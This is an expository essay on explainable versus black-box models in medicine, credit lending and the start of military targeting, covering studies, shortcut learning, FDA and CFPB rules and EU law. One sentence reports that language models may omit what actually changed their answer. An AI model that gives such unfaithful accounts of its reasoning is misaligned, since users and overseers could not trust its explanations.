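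Still, a user who sees that the network treats two throats as similar cannot tell whether it matched their colour, their texture or the lighting. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) asks whether building such a component into a network's last layers, rather than adding it afterwards, makes any difference to faithfulness. He calls regression models and decision trees strongly interpretable, and networks with interpretable parts moderately interpretable. He thinks a regression model or tree is unlikely to match a deep network that does exceptionally well at a medical task. Rudin's rule would therefore require much more if moderately interpretable models counted as alternatives, but doctors would gain less understanding from them.

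Grote discusses a network of this kind that Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, built to judge whether lesions in mammograms are cancerous. Radiologists had an AUC of 0.91, and the network had about 0.84. Grote says the network comes close to the radiologists, but in about 16 of 100 pairs of one cancerous and one non-cancerous lesion, it would rate the wrong lesion as more likely to be cancerous, compared with 9 for the radiologists. It is also unclear how an unrestricted network would have performed, so the study does not show how much interpretability reduced accuracy.

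Despite these doubts, Grote finds interpretable design the most promising approach for medicine. He argues that some models with top benchmark results do worse on other data, and that a restricted model may perform more consistently across hospitals. If accuracy and interpretability still conflict, he prefers a model whose workings people know reasonably well to one that usually performs superbly but can fail badly. He accepts that this is a value judgement, and that new networks could overturn the claim that simple models are accurate enough.

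Simple models cannot replace a chatbot, but to make a narrow prediction from free text, developers can sometimes convert the text into meaningful features for a simple model, as the New York team did with repair tickets.

### Simple rules with unclear features

A model can have a simple form and still be hard to understand. For example, a developer could build a points score from three intermediate numbers in a deep network. People could add up the points but would not know what they represented. Rudin can answer that her claim is about models with meaningful features, and this score does not use them. But someone has to create those features, and she acknowledges that many organisations lack the expertise to do this.

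Even features with ordinary names can conceal a judgement. Angelino and colleagues used New York police records to predict whether officers would find a weapon on someone they had stopped and searched. One of their rule lists predicts a weapon if the reason for the stop was a suspicious object or if the stop was in an area run by the transit authority, and no weapon otherwise. The rules are clear, but an officer decided what looked suspicious, and the list cannot show whether that decision was sound. Angelino and colleagues also warn that their lists are not causal models and should not be used to make policy.

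### Secrecy, cost and the burden of proof

A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if anyone could copy its model onto a sheet of paper. Rudin thinks only policy can solve this problem. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that everyone can then use, which might attract universities and charities. She also concedes that applying her rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

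Some companies argue that keeping a scoring model secret stops people from gaming it. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises her credit score also becomes more likely to repay. This is possible only if the features in the score help cause repayment. If a score penalises recent moves only because they often follow a job loss, an applicant could improve her score by not reporting a move, without becoming more likely to repay.

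Interpretable models can also take more work to build, because the search for a good model is harder and someone has to define what interpretability means for the task. Rudin answers that, in high-stakes decisions, the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra work.

Her rule would also require a regulator to decide what counts as the same level of performance, including whether 0.900 is close enough to 0.917, on which patients, and at which threshold. Rudin's weaker proposal would leave that judgement open and only require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An organisation that wants to keep its black box has little reason to build a good interpretable model, although Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to encourage a careful attempt.

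## Medicine: whether testing can stand in for explanation

A hospital that chooses a black-box model for its accuracy needs a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on knowing how it works. Doctors have long trusted some drugs in this way. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use both because patients who take them do better.

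The philosopher Alex John London applied this reasoning to machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper that defends explainability, quotes his remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are "commonplace in medicine". London gives the most weight to accuracy that empirical evidence supports.

### The argument for validation

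The argument runs as follows:

1. Doctors may use a treatment whose mechanism nobody understands if trials show that it does more good than harm.
2. Researchers can test a model on patients, as they test a drug.
3. The trial results are what justify using the drug, and an account of its mechanism is not required.
4. Doctors may therefore use a well-tested model that nobody can explain.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a model's output for an individual patient. For example, a heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what in that area influenced the output. They recommend thorough validation instead, both internal (on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data) and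 external (on patients from other hospitals). They also warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) add in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that a post-hoc explanation can do harm by giving doctors "ersatz understanding". A doctor who reads a surrogate model's output may believe she understands the black box, when she has only seen an approximation of it. Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, and to require clinical trials for more medical AI products.

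*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study in which Shad and colleagues trained three networks to grade dementia from brain scans. Each graded more than 82 per cent of the test scans correctly, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. A doctor with only one of the networks would see only its set of regions and might conclude that the disease showed there. LIME's results may have been accurate for all three, since the networks could have relied on different regions.

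Whether tests are good enough depends on how closely testing a model resembles testing a drug, not on the weakness of post-hoc explanations.

### Accuracy on records and benefit to patients

A drug trial compares patients who get the drug with patients who do not. Tests of a model often only compare its predictions with past records, so they cannot show whether patients would be better off if doctors used the model.

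Hildt describes a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and raised an alarm if it detected a cardiac arrest, without giving reasons. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, although a larger share of its alarms were false.

Blomberg and colleagues then ran a trial, published in 2021, that randomised whether dispatchers saw an alert when the model detected a possible arrest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1 per cent) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial included too few arrests to rule out a gain of six or seven percentage points.

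Hildt suggests that dispatchers may have distrusted alerts that gave no reasons, but notes that nobody has studied why the alerts made so little difference. There may also have been little room for improvement, because dispatchers without the alerts already recognised nine in ten of the arrests the model flagged.

The trial partly supports London's argument, because it answered a question that no explanation of the model could. But it also shows that high accuracy on past records is not equivalent to a successful drug trial. To get equivalent evidence, researchers have to test the model together with the people who use it.

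### Drugs stay the same while hospitals change

An aspirin tablet contains the same compound wherever a patient takes it, but a model's inputs vary with the scanner, the staff and the patients. Oh and Jin accept that someone may rely on a model's predictions without knowing why they are right, but the justification comes from the model's record on the population used to validate it. Three well-known cases show how a model can fail outside that population.

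*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

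About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH images, so a network could do well just by recognising the hospital. In the test on new images from both, roughly 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80 per cent of the other images came from the NIH. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and guesses when both images come from the same place. Its AUC is then

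0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86,

although it knows nothing about lungs. Recognising the hospital was also easy. A network trained to do it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images. Zech and colleagues found the fault by testing on images from Indiana. Heat maps then helped to show how a network could tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal marker that staff place in the corner of an X-ray.

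During the pandemic, developers trained many networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt networks of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere.

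External testing revealed the drop, and explanation methods helped to find the cause. Attribution maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images. The researchers also used a second network to alter images so that the classifier's COVID-19 score rose or fell, and they edited markers by hand to check that the output changed. The edits are stronger evidence than the maps, since Adebayo and colleagues found that maps can highlight a tag even when the model does not depend on it. Editing an image is also a test, but it measures a feature's effect rather than the model's accuracy.

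DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because external testing can also miss a shortcut. Suppose two hospitals both use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A model that recognises portable machines would seem accurate at both hospitals, but would fail if one of them began using the machines for everyone. Accuracy at a second hospital therefore does not prove that a model uses no shortcut, which is a serious objection to relying on validation alone. The example does not show that a post-hoc explanation would find the shortcut.

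These two studies examined research models from years ago, but the problem persists. The 2026 audit of Sybil found that ECG electrodes raised the model's cancer scores, even though it had done well in several tests. Some possible shortcuts are also invisible to people. *Essentials for AI Research in Cardiology* reports that Gichoya and colleagues built a network that accurately predicted patients' race from medical images alone. A diagnostic network does not necessarily use this information, but a radiologist could not look for it on a heat map. Comparing error rates between racial groups would be a more direct way to detect any harm.

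### The Epic sepsis model

The third case is a model that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, supplied the model and had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

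Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight of the flagged stays were false alarms.

Wong and colleagues discovered this without needing an explanation of the model. But the model was a form of logistic regression, so it was a black box only because Epic kept it secret. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the model had used doctors' orders for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. If Epic had published the list of features, a doctor could have objected, before any hospital had collected data, that such an order usually means somebody already suspects an infection.

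Epic released a revised model in 2022 that relied less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Wong's figures therefore do not describe the current version. Kamran and colleagues (2024) studied the original model at the same hospital. When they left out predictions made after doctors had recognised a possible case, the model did no better than chance.

Supporters of validation can answer that each hospital should test a model on its own patients and repeat the test regularly. Such testing would have caught all three failures, but it is harder for small hospitals. If a hospital has 50 sepsis cases and the model detects 30 of them, the estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 74 per cent. The hospital could not tell whether the model misses about a quarter of its cases or half.

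### Whether an average holds for one patient

Even a large, recent test in the right hospital gives an average, which can hide poor results for a small group. A model that is right for 95 per cent of 10,000 patients could be right for only 57 per cent of the 500 who have a rare form of the disease.

Researchers deal with the same problem in drugs by reporting results for subgroups. This works for models too, provided that somebody thinks to test the subgroup and it has enough patients. For a patient who belongs to no tested subgroup, it would help to know why the model gave its output, but Ghassemi and colleagues think current methods cannot provide that kind of explanation.

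Doctors can get some protection against wrong predictions without an explanation. Software can warn them that a patient's test result is missing, or that her values lie outside the range in the training data. Such a warning gives the doctor a reason to doubt that the model's average accuracy applies to this patient, though the prediction may still be correct.

### What patients want to know

Doctors also have to answer patients' questions. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that a good explanation depends on what puzzles the person asking. They describe three reasons why a patient might question a diagnosis that involved AI:

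- She faces a major decision and wants to know how certain the diagnosis is. The doctor needs to tell her how accurate the model is and why he followed or rejected its advice.
- The diagnosis surprises her, because she expected a different disease or none. She needs to know why the evidence counts against what she expected.
- She suspects that something went wrong, perhaps because the developer has a commercial interest or nobody tested the model on people like her. She may need to know who built and tested it, and she may want a second opinion.

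Validation resolves much of the question about certainty. A list of influential features does little to resolve the question about commercial interests, and it may not help the surprised patient because it often does not show why the model rejected the alternative. Ploug and Holm add that patients usually get an explanation that has been simplified twice, first by the software and then by the doctor.

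Their argument therefore counts against relying on explanation methods as much as against relying on accuracy. Still, some patients need to know how the model reached its output. Ploug and Holm give the example of a patient who learns that a certain test result is important to the model but knows that she never had the test, and so finds a possible error that no accuracy figure would reveal.

London might reply that doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements either. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* similarly calls the human brain a black box and says that people rationalise their decisions afterwards, but adds that a patient can question a doctor about the parts of a decision that matter to her. Language models can answer questions too, though Young's experiments show that they may leave out what changed their answer.

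Reasons matter most when patients or families dispute a decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites research finding that a major cause of conflict over ending treatment is poor communication about what to expect and about whether doctors are stopping because treatment is futile or because resources are scarce. An accurate survival estimate does not show which reason applies. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when AI helps decide who gets scarce treatment.

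Members of the public may care more about accuracy than explanation in medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in Britain that considered medical and non-medical uses of AI. The jurors generally preferred accuracy to explainability in the medical scenarios, but not in recruitment or criminal justice. The scenarios assumed that a more explainable system would be less accurate, so the jurors' answers do not apply where a simple model performs as well as a complex one.

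### What the FDA asks of decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must give recommendations to health professionals without replacing their judgement, and it must let them independently review the basis of a recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

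The agency explains how it applies these conditions in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance itself is not binding. These are some of its examples:

| Software | Does the FDA apply device rules? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from named guidelines and shows how the patient matches them | No | A doctor can review the basis |
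| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No, by choice | It gives a single output, but one that is clinically appropriate |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Yes | The doctor has too little time to review the basis |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Yes | It gives a specific diagnosis and the decision is urgent |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without adequately disclosing its inputs | Yes | A doctor cannot review the basis |
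| Looks for abnormalities in a scan | Yes | It analyses a medical image |

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends describing the software's purpose, inputs and general method in plain language, along with the data behind it and its validation results. The doctor should also see relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected inputs. The mammogram software does not allow independent review, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it considered, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

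Much of this information concerns validation rather than the model's internal steps, so a complex or secret model can qualify for the exemption. At a March 2026 town hall on FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that even software based on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review.

Doctors could think they understand a model's recommendation when they don't. A developer could use SHAP to list the variables that influenced the recommendation, and a doctor might find the list convincing even if it described the model badly. The FDA says developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it recommends no particular test and sets no standard for how accurately an explanation must describe the model.

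If a doctor cannot review the basis for software's recommendations, the FDA regulates the software as a medical device. It does not ban the software or require the developer to make it explainable. Developers can therefore avoid device regulation by explaining their software, but only for some kinds of software. A neural network that reads scans, for example, remains a device however well its developer explains it.

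Regulators do not always require the kind of evidence for devices that London's comparison with drugs suggests. Many devices reach the market through premarket notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. A black-box model can therefore enter use without a randomised trial like the one in Copenhagen.

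TechTarget reported that the FDA already listed sepsis prediction tools as devices in its 2022 guidance, the version before the 2026 one. In 2024 the agency authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore.

The FDA is also considering how to assess devices based on generative AI, whose outputs can vary even when the input stays the same. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) suggested a "competency assessment" loosely inspired by how doctors are trained and evaluated. Developers would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. The paper does not set policy. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among its priorities for guidance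 in fiscal year 2027.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could catch changes that a single trial would miss, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients. But some errors would reach patients before monitoring caught them, and a hospital would detect them only if it later learned the correct diagnosis and compared it with the device's output.

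## Finance: the reasons owed to a refused borrower

Amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 gave refused credit applicants in the US a right to specific reasons, so a lender cannot simply reply that its model is accurate. Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes behind this right. It makes lenders less likely to discriminate, because they must explain their decisions, and it helps applicants improve their finances or correct a mistake in their records.

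### What a US lender must disclose

The lender gives its reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice. It must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and if it refuses her, it must either list the "principal reasons" or tell her that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the details in Regulation B. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade group America's Credit Unions, quotes a provision that bars lenders from just citing their internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

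The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender must name a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. If a model's score falls in a middle band and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review. The law sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

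Many lenders use a checklist to give their reasons for refusing a borrower. The sample notice in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists more than 20, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy". Ticking the nearest one is not enough. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

An applicant can learn very little from even an accurate notice, because the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. The woman in the first section, whose two changes of address took her over the bank's limit, might read only "length of residence". She would not learn how much the moves mattered or how long she should wait before applying again.

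### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB confirmed in Circular 2022-03 that lenders owe accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. It added in Circular 2023-03 that lenders using artificial intelligence may not rely on the sample checklist if its entries do not specifically and accurately give the principal reasons.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Under the bureau's notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the bureau must not enforce or rely on the documents.

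The withdrawal changed lenders' duties very little, since the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which still require accurate reasons. The warning against ticking the nearest reason is still in Regulation B's appendix. Lenders and applicants have lost an explicit statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, but no new rule exempts complex models.

In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, a neutral criterion could break the rules if it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend it to. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that a neutral criterion now counts as discrimination only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group. The duty to give reasons stayed the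 same. But "length of residence" could be an accurate reason whether the lender chose that feature because it predicts default or because it stands in for national origin, and the borrower could not tell which from the notice.

### One refusal, several accurate lists

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons. The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

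These methods can produce different reasons even for a very simple model. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 120. An applicant gets 90.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 35 | 37 | 2 | 60 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | 20 | 33 | 18 |
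| Existing debt | 40 | 50 | 10 | 47 | 7 |
| Total | 90 | 122 | 32 | 140 | 50 |

If the notice gives two reasons, the first method selects the length of her credit history and her debt, while the second selects her payment record and the length of her credit history. Her payment record is far below the average for all applicants, but applicants who barely pass have records almost as poor. Both lists describe the model correctly, and the CFPB would accept either. But an applicant who received the second list might spend a year improving her payment record when her debt was the larger obstacle to passing.

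Interactions between factors also make a refusal harder to explain, because both of the CFPB's methods assume that each factor has its own points, which can be compared with an average. If high debt raises the risk only for people with a short credit history, the increase comes from both factors together, and the lender needs a rule for dividing it between them.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed such a rule, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from a model that estimates the probability p of default. Their procedure works as follows:

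1. Convert the probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which such models usually add up their effects.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments.
4. Switch the groups one at a time from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's values, and record how much each switch changes the log-odds.
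5. Average each group's change over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value relative to the reference applicant.
6. Name the groups with the largest values as the reasons.

Unlike SHAP, this procedure doesn't average over other applicants. The model runs once for every combination of the two people's values, which is 1,024 times for ten features but only 32 for five groups of features.

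Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten features. They used a neural network that could not, for example, lower its estimate of default risk because someone had more late payments. Its AUC on test data was 0.797, compared with 0.787 for an unrestricted network, so the restriction did not make it less accurate. They refused anyone whose risk was above 25 per cent. The reference applicant, who had the 75th-percentile value of every feature, had a risk of 1.6 per cent. The table shows how the procedure divided the difference in log-odds between this applicant and each of two refused applicants.

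| Group of features | Applicant with a 29.4% risk | Applicant with an 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Balances owed | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Share of accounts more than half used | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| Late and overdue payments | 0% | 75.7% |

The first applicant's notice would list the length of her credit history and her recent inquiries, and the second's would list late payments and the length of his credit history. Without grouping, three of the second applicant's top four reasons would have been different measures of late payment.

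Grouping can also make a reason less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group of features about revolving credit, such as credit cards. If this group makes a large contribution, the lender still can't tell whether to write that the balance was high, the limit was low or the applicant had used too much of the limit. The lender also can't generally get a group's contribution by adding up its features' separate contributions. For the second applicant, the two balance features' separate shares added up to about −2.9 per cent, but their share as a group was −5.5 per cent.

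The test shows that the procedure produces readable reasons from a complex model. But the customers were simulated, and nobody checked whether real applicants could understand or use the reasons.

### Which of its choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues treat the procedure as a way of ranking all possible notices of a given length. Among notices that give two reasons, the one naming the two groups with the largest contributions has the highest average contribution. They ask whether anything in the law or its purposes justifies that ranking, and examine two of the choices behind it.

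They see good reasons to choose a reference applicant who only just qualifies. A notice should explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and show the applicant where she fell short. The first of the CFPB's two methods also uses applicants who barely passed. Nair and colleagues allow this choice, but their worked example uses a much stronger applicant.

The applicant with a 29.4 per cent risk was only 0.22 above the limit in log-odds but 3.24 above the reference applicant, so the procedure explains a gap almost 15 times as large as the one that kept her from getting a card. The length of her credit history accounts for most of the larger gap. But her three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, so she would probably have been approved without them, and she could avoid new inquiries more easily than lengthen her credit history.

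Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a lender should treat interactions between factors. In their example, a short credit history and high use of credit limits together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
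| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, but improving either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded her use of credit limits incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check that record.

Ranking factors by their individual effects would solve this problem but create another. When either of two factors is enough to cause the whole penalty, as with the late payments and debt in an earlier example, improving one alone changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Dividing the penalty would at least attribute part of it to each factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender needs a further argument for dividing joint effects, because Regulation B requires the actual principal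 reasons without defining how interactions affect their order. In their example, the lender could avoid choosing between these methods by listing every factor in a four-reason notice, but it would still have to choose if the model had dozens of interacting features.

### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who mainly wants to know what would have got her the loan can ask for a counterfactual instead of a list of reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed statements of the form "had your income been X, you would have been approved". Unlike a US notice, such a statement includes an amount.

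To find one, a computer looks for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired output y′. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the desired one, and λ controls how heavily. The computer increases λ until the output is close enough. The second term divides the change in each feature by MADₖ and adds up the results. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between people's values for that feature and the median. A change of $5,000 therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely between people. This measure of distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

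Suppose a bank calculates a score by subtracting half of an applicant's debt from her income, both in thousands of dollars, and approves applicants who score at least 36. An applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 16 scores 30. She could reach 36 by raising her income to 44, by cutting her debt to 4, or through infinitely many other combinations, such as an income of 41 and a debt of 10.

The measure of distance determines which change the borrower is told about. If the MAD is $10,000 for both features, raising her income by $6,000 has a distance of 6/10 = 0.6 and reducing her debt by $12,000 has a distance of 12/10 = 1.2, so the higher income comes first. If debts vary more and their MAD is $30,000, reducing her debt has a distance of only 0.4 and comes first instead. Neither result accounts for which change she would find easier. A bank can limit the search to features that people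 can change, or give several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest.

Nair and colleagues consider using the nearest approved point as their reference applicant, but raise two difficulties. The boundary between approval and refusal is estimated from data, so the exact amount in a counterfactual is uncertain. The reference also differs for every applicant, which makes it harder for a bank to explain its decisions consistently.

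A true counterfactual can also conceal an unfair rule. Suppose the bank requires a score of 36 in this applicant's neighbourhood and 30 everywhere else. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of $44,000. She would also have got it at another address with the same finances, but the bank can choose not to mention this. An auditor who tested only the statement about income would find it faithful to the model, and would have to test addresses as well to find the neighbourhood rule. A counterfactual about the model's inputs also ignores how those inputs affect one another in reality, which a causal model can represent.

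### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It also gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit scores raised the question of who makes the decision, because one company often calculates the score and another refuses the customer.

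The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA, which told her the score and roughly how its method worked but kept the details secret. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. Had the court agreed, the agency would have owed the woman no explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

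US law requires the lender to explain a refusal. In the CFPB's sample notice, the lender tells the applicant that the credit reporting agency "played no part in our decision and is unable to supply specific reasons". If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if inquiries are among them. The lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal in addition to these factors.

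The 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, on the refused phone contract described earlier, deals with what the explanation must contain. The explanation is meant to let people use their GDPR right to challenge an automated decision. The counterfactual the court suggested has the same weakness as Wachter and colleagues' proposal, because the court did not specify which of the many possible changes a company should report.

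Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when the decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of system that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

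A loan officer's involvement therefore does not remove this right, although it can mean that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply. The lender must explain the decision, so a bank that buys a secret model will need enough information from the seller to do so. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not prescribe a method of explanation or a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

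### What supervisors ask about the whole model

Bank supervisors worry less about one refusal than about whether a faulty model could cause large losses. The main US guidance on this was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

The new text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that independent experts challenge a model's design, and that banks compare its outputs with actual outcomes and monitor it as customers and markets change. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the regulators suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as more practical checks. A bank could therefore compare a black box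 with a simpler model instead of explaining it. The same principles apply to models from outside sellers, even if a seller withholds the code or data.

The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. A bank that follows the guidance may still be unable to give a refused applicant accurate reasons, because a credit model can predict losses well across many loans even if nobody can say which features led to a particular refusal.

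In *Managing Explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) consider how supervisors should treat models that are hard to explain. They point out that common explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable, and that complex models may struggle to meet existing rules on model risk. They suggest letting banks use such models if the models perform better and the banks manage the risks properly. They would be stricter about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates. This minimum would limit the damage if a model underestimated the risk and nobody could tell from its workings.

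## The military: what a commander must know before acting on a model's output

A borrower who is refused a loan can ask for reasons, and a patient can question her doctor. But a person whom a model marks as a military target usually learns nothing until the attack, and no rule entitles her or her family to an explanation. The attacking side therefore has to question the model's output before it attacks.

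Commanders also have less evidence to check a model against than doctors or lenders do. A bank eventually finds out which borrowers repaid, but after an air strike, the attacker may never learn who was in the building. If it records every dead man as a fighter, its records will match a model's prediction that they were fighters even when that prediction was wrong. Training data are scarce because an army has few images of an enemy's newest vehicles. It keeps those images secret, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests.

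The enemy also tries to make the model fail. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about military technology, describes an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a detector on US Marines walking around, then challenged eight of the Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector found none of them. The story is an official's recollection, not a published experiment, but in it people deliberately caused a distribution shift without knowing how the model worked.

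### What the law asks of the person who decides

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main rules for attacks. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept its basic principles as binding custom. Three of them matter most here:

- **Distinction.** An attacker may aim only at fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objects. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.
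- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one.

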